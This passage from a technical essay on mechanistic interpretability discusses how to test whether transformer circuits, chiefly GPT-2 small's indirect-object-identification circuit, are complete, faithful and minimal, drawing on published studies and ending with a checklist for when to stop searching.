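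A mechanism counts as missing only if the old circuit does worse than the new one on the new prompts, by more than circuits from repeated runs differ among themselves. Adding the recurring new edges to the old circuit must also close the gap, and adding the same number of random edges should not. If the old circuit does just as well as the new one, the new edges are not evidence of a missing mechanism, however many there are.

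Even after a successful transfer, the same components may carry different signals, as seen in head 9.9. The researcher can check for this by copying the signal from one kind of prompt into the other and seeing whether the head still attends to the right word. In a similar test, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the last token. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band.

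An interchangeable route may also be one that the model uses alongside the first, like the second input to an OR gate. The transfer test can't detect this, because it measures only whether each route is sufficient. The pair test for OR gates can detect it if the researcher applies that test in the full model to the edges found only in the old circuit and those found only in the new one. If the model still performs the task when either set is removed, but not when both are, a complete description has to include both routes.

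## Measuring what is still missing and deciding when to stop

These searches add components to the list but don't show how much is still missing. Faithfulness doesn't show this either. The published IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, but a 13-head version with no backup or negative name movers came even closer to the full model.

The smaller circuit probably scores so well because the effects of its omissions cancel. Wang and colleagues report that the 26-head circuit has a logit difference of about 3.10. Removing negative head 11.10 raises it to 3.13, removing negative head 10.7 raises it to 3.27, and removing both raises it to 4.07. The 13-head circuit omits both negative heads, which raises its score, and the backup heads, which lowers it. A faithfulness score measures only the net effect, so it can miss large omissions whose effects cancel.

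### Three ways to sample removals

Completeness has to hold for every possible set of removed components, and even a circuit with 26 heads has too many sets to test. A version of the IOI circuit with 963 edges has about 10²⁹⁰ such sets.

Wang and colleagues chose sets of heads to remove in three ways. They drew ten sets at random, removed whole classes such as all the name movers, and ran a greedy search for sets that would expose a large gap between circuit and model. Each step of the search sampled a few of the remaining heads and added the most damaging one to the set. The main text describes the search as maximising the gap, but the algorithm in the appendix picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score.

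Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the 26-head circuit and the full model, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The faithfulness figure is also 87%, by coincidence.) Random sets may be a weak test because they contain 13 heads on average, and removing half the circuit can damage both the circuit and the model so badly that the gap between them is small. The four greedy sets listed in the paper contain only four to seven heads.

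The gap of 3.09 shows that the full model has something the circuit lacks, at least when those particular heads are removed. The missing part could be an unlisted head, or a listed head acting at an unlisted token position, since the circuit specifies positions too. It may not matter on an ordinary run, because removing the heads may itself have triggered the compensation. The greedy search also found similarly large gaps for the 13-head circuit, so its worst case doesn't show that the longer list is an improvement. The evidence for improvement comes from the random sets and whole classes, which easily exposed the 13-head circuit as incomplete.

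Wang and colleagues found the greedy sets hard to interpret because they mix heads from several classes. However, all four listed sets include at least one induction head and one previous-token head. The model may therefore have another route for detecting the repeated name, though four sets are weak evidence. A researcher could follow this up by removing one of these sets and scoring the remaining heads with conditional co-ablation.

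### Do all the listed heads belong?

The minimality test checks for the opposite fault, including heads the circuit doesn't need. Of the 26 heads, duplicate-token head 0.1 had the largest effect. Removing it after the other two duplicate-token heads lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. At the other extreme, removing backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

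With the other two name movers gone, removing name mover 9.6 unexpectedly raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The head passed because the test counts changes in either direction, but this result is poor evidence that it helps. The test is also lenient because the researchers could choose which heads to remove first, and for some heads they had to choose carefully to get a clear effect.

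### Removing the whole circuit

Many researchers now use the cheaper test of deleting the whole circuit and scoring what remains. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) measures completeness in this way, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scales the result as

(score without the circuit − score with everything removed) / (score of the intact model − score with everything removed)

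A perfect circuit gets 0 because removing it leaves none of the behaviour. If the intact model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0, and the model without the circuit 0.7, the result is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, so a fifth of the behaviour remains.

A circuit can pass this test and still be badly incomplete. If two heads feed an AND gate, deleting either one switches the gate off, so a circuit that lists only one of them passes. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit to pass needs every input of each OR gate and adder, but only one input of each AND gate. Faithfulness has the opposite weakness, because a circuit can pass that test with only one input of each OR gate. With their idealised gates, a circuit that passes both tests perfectly must therefore contain every input. Real circuits rarely pass either test perfectly, but using both is still a much stronger check than using one.

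For the 75 copying circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that removing the circuit cut accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. Yet circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of prompt often shared less than half their edges. Nearly all of them did equally well on the removal test, so passing it doesn't show which of the differing edges belong in the description.

Removal also destroys a behaviour if the circuit contains components that the model needs for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to other tasks. They give a circuit a removal score, where 1 means as much damage as patching every candidate head, and then compute

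net = removal score on the target task − average removal score on the other tasks

The first term can't exceed 1, and improvements on other tasks count as zero. A circuit that scores 0.9 on IOI and averages 0.7 on subject–verb agreement, addition and the other control tasks has a net score of 0.2. Tasks can legitimately share components such as induction heads, so a low net score is a reason to examine the shared heads rather than discard them.

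If the behaviour survives the removal, the circuit may be missing a component, or later components may be compensating. Vaidyanathan and colleagues distinguish the two by holding some later heads at their normal values during the removal. This raised the measured effect of the name movers from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of the backup name movers from 0.74 to 0.60, so the backups no longer seemed more important.

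### How the method changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit with different methods and gets scores from below 0% to above 100%. Scores are much higher when the test removes unlisted edges instead of unlisted heads, and lower when it uses values from individual three-name sentences instead of their average. The score also depends on which name comes first, whether the test distinguishes token positions, and how many sentences go into the average. The version closest to the published hypothesis removes edges at specific positions, and its median score is well over 100%.

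The score also depends on whether the researcher averages the logit differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. The real circuit's scores also vary widely between prompts, so it matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

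The IOI circuit also scores much lower under causal scrubbing, so it has no single faithfulness score, and a percentage is informative only when reported with the method used to measure it.

Researchers should test a circuit at the level of detail they claim for it, by testing edges if they claim that certain edges matter and specific token positions if they specify those. Other choices, such as the type of ablation, determine what the circuit has to explain. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Mean ablation over sentences with three names keeps that information and tests only the choice between names.

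### Formal tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the usual criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two came from small transformers whose weights encode a handwritten program, so the right circuit was known. The other four, from trained models, were an induction circuit, the IOI circuit, a circuit for completing a range of years, and one for predicting the next argument name in a Python docstring (the text that documents a function).

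The first test, for equivalence, checks whether the circuit and the model each score higher on about half the prompts. The researchers allowed 40% to 60%. The second, for independence, removes the circuit and checks whether how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the intact model does on it. The third, for minimality, compares the effect of removing each edge in the circuit with the effect of removing an edge from a randomly added path.

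| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year ranges | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These failures are less serious than they sound. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below its model would fail the equivalence test completely, because the test ignores the size of the difference. For the same reason, a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. A circuit can fail the independence test if any trace of the model's preferences remains after the circuit is removed. Passing results also call for caution, because a small sample makes it harder to detect a failure of equivalence or independence, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss one.

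The researchers could delete about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the year circuit's with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit is minimal in its edges. This doesn't contradict the minimality results for the 26 heads, because a head can be useful even if some of its edges are not. A published circuit can therefore include unnecessary edges and still lack necessary components.

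In easier tests, the IOI and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which is strong evidence that they capture something real. The removal results were less clear. Removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from similar prompts with key words changed, but not when the replacement values were zeros (zero ablation). Shi and colleagues conclude that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

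### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Automated searches use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, so a misleading score can make them pick the worse one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They measured faithfulness by how closely each circuit's whole distribution of predictions matched the model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit's answer agreed with the model's, except on the year-range task, where they counted valid answers. They recorded a misranking whenever the more faithful circuit did worse on the second measure.

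The table gives the results for circuits that four search methods found on four tasks, including IOI. The replacement values came from other prompts.

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimates | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| Gradients averaged over several inputs | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| Greedy removal (ACDC) | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Learned masks | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

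The losses are small. Each circuit ran on 100 test prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a one-point loss on IOI is three answers out of 300, and many of these misrankings are near ties. Misrankings were more common with other kinds of replacement. Across the four methods, the overall rate was 18% with values from other prompts, 28% with averages and 41% with zeros. In a separate experiment, the researchers took the published circuit for the year-range task and swapped components in it to make candidates. With zeros as the replacement values, ranking by faithfulness got 53% of those pairs wrong, with an average loss of 26 points.

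Geng and colleagues blame the replaced signals around the circuit because they change the conditions in which its components work. They took 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the two circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both the original and new prompts. Because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, this result shows that the surrounding signals can decide a ranking, but not how often they are the main cause.

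The second measure isn't a neutral standard either, because it also comes from running the circuit with replaced signals. Matching the model's top answer and matching its whole distribution are different goals, so the two measures will inevitably disagree sometimes. The study gives good reason not to trust a small difference in faithfulness, especially under zero ablation. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show which circuit in a pair is closer to the real mechanism.

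### Published circuits as answer keys

Grading a search tool against an incomplete published circuit counts any missing components it finds as errors. Suppose 25 heads perform a task and the published list has 20 of them. A tool that finds exactly those 20 gets a perfect score, but one that finds all 25 is marked as having five false positives, so only 80% of its answers count as correct.

The published circuit may also be a weak standard. In Geng and colleagues' tests, the published docstring circuit matched the model's answer only 34% of the time, while circuits from ACDC averaged 36% and those from learned masks 37%. The published IOI circuit matched its model's answer 99% of the time, so the problem is much worse for some tasks than for others.

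An answer key can also contain edges that a search tool shouldn't be expected to find, because the key and the tool use different kinds of ablation. In one of the hand-written programs, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the edge looks necessary, but swapping in values from another input leaves it intact, so the edge looks irrelevant. Three search tools that swapped in values seemed to make mistakes when they were scored against a key made with zero ablation. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* made the key with the tools' own method instead, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

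A high overlap with the published circuit doesn't guarantee that a circuit works, because one missing component can break the mechanism while barely changing the overlap. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found that two gradient methods both overlapped well with known circuits, although one produced more faithful circuits. *PAHQ* (2025), a paper on faster circuit discovery, cites their finding that a circuit can share 90% of its nodes with a published one and have a faithfulness of 0% or 51%.

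Haklay and colleagues raise a related problem with grading AI agents against human analyses, because published descriptions of components' roles can be wrong or incomplete. Their criticism does not cover missing heads, since their agent started from the complete list of components. They also found that the model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the IOI circuit's heads and roles from memory, with some mistakes. The agent still used the experimental results, as its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than about 70% of the signal in them with shuffled values. An agent that searches for missing components might likewise reproduce a well-known list from memory, including its omissions.

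It is better to treat a published circuit as a minimum. A tool should be penalized for missing a well-established head, but a head outside the published circuit should count as undecided until someone tests it. Hand-written programs avoid this problem because their circuits are known, but they may lack the redundancy of trained models. Researchers can also compare a tool's circuits with random ones of the same size, as Hsu and colleagues did for their own method because they considered the manual circuits imperfect.

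### How complete does a circuit need to be?

The whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, so completeness is useful only if the circuit is also small enough to understand. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of a model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance, which is a sensible target for a first explanation.

An approximate circuit can also be useful, because researchers can directly check the predictions and edits they base on it. Wang and colleagues used theirs to predict that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes when both names were repeated, and it did. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Seth and colleagues built their toolkit partly so that researchers could use circuits to prune, compress, edit or fine-tune models. An edit works if it changes the intended behaviour and leaves other abilities alone, even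 if the circuit behind it was missing some heads.

Completeness matters much more for claims about what a model does not do. The 13-head IOI circuit has no head that lowers the right name's score, so someone who trusted its excellent faithfulness could wrongly conclude that GPT-2 small has no such heads. Such a claim covers everything outside the circuit, so evidence about the circuit's own components can't establish it. A researcher can say only that a particular search, on particular prompts, found nothing with an effect above a stated size.

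### A checklist for stopping

Before testing a circuit, the researcher should write down the claim, the kinds of prompt it covers, the replacement values and the largest acceptable gap. Otherwise it is too easy to pick whichever version of a test the circuit passes. The researcher should start with the tests that need fewer resources.

| Test | Warning sign | Claim that a pass permits |
|---|---|---|
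| 1. Run the circuit alone on new prompts, with at least two kinds of replacement value | The score changes greatly with the method, varies widely between prompts or exceeds the model's | The circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on these prompts |
| 2. Remove the whole circuit, and compare the damage with random circuits and other tasks | The behaviour survives, or unrelated tasks fail too | The behaviour depends on something in the circuit |
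| 3. Remove each group of heads with the same role and search again | Other heads become more important | This search found no strong backup for that group |
| 4. Patch in both directions, then test likely pairs | A component matters in only one direction, or a pair matters more than its members | The tested components have no hidden alternatives among those paired with them |
| 5. Remove weak heads in groups, with random groups as controls | The chosen group has a much larger effect than the random ones | The groups tested have no combined effect above the stated size |
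| 6. Replace every input that the explanation calls irrelevant | Performance falls | The listed connections account for the measured share of the behaviour |
| 7. Compare the circuit with ones found on new kinds of prompt | The old circuit does worse than the new one | The circuit also covers those kinds of prompt |
| 8. Search for removals that separate the circuit from the model | A small set produces a large gap | This search found no gap above the stated size |
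| 9. Remove each listed component, with and without others that do the same job | The effect is no larger than for a randomly added component | Every listed component contributes in at least one tested condition |

Whenever a test leads to a new component, the researcher should repeat the first two tests, because adding a component can make a circuit less faithful. It also helps to predict how many components the next search will find, as Gao and Gao did. A count far above the prediction, like the one they found for the last layers of Qwen, is a clear sign that the search isn't finished.

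For prediction or editing, a researcher can reasonably stop after the first two tests and the seventh if the gaps are acceptable and the prediction or edit works. Claiming that the circuit explains how the model performs the task requires all nine tests. To rule out a mechanism, the researcher must also test for it directly, by changing the information it would use and checking whether the full model's answers change. The answers could stay the same because two routes cancel each other, so the third and fourth tests should cover the components most likely to carry that information.
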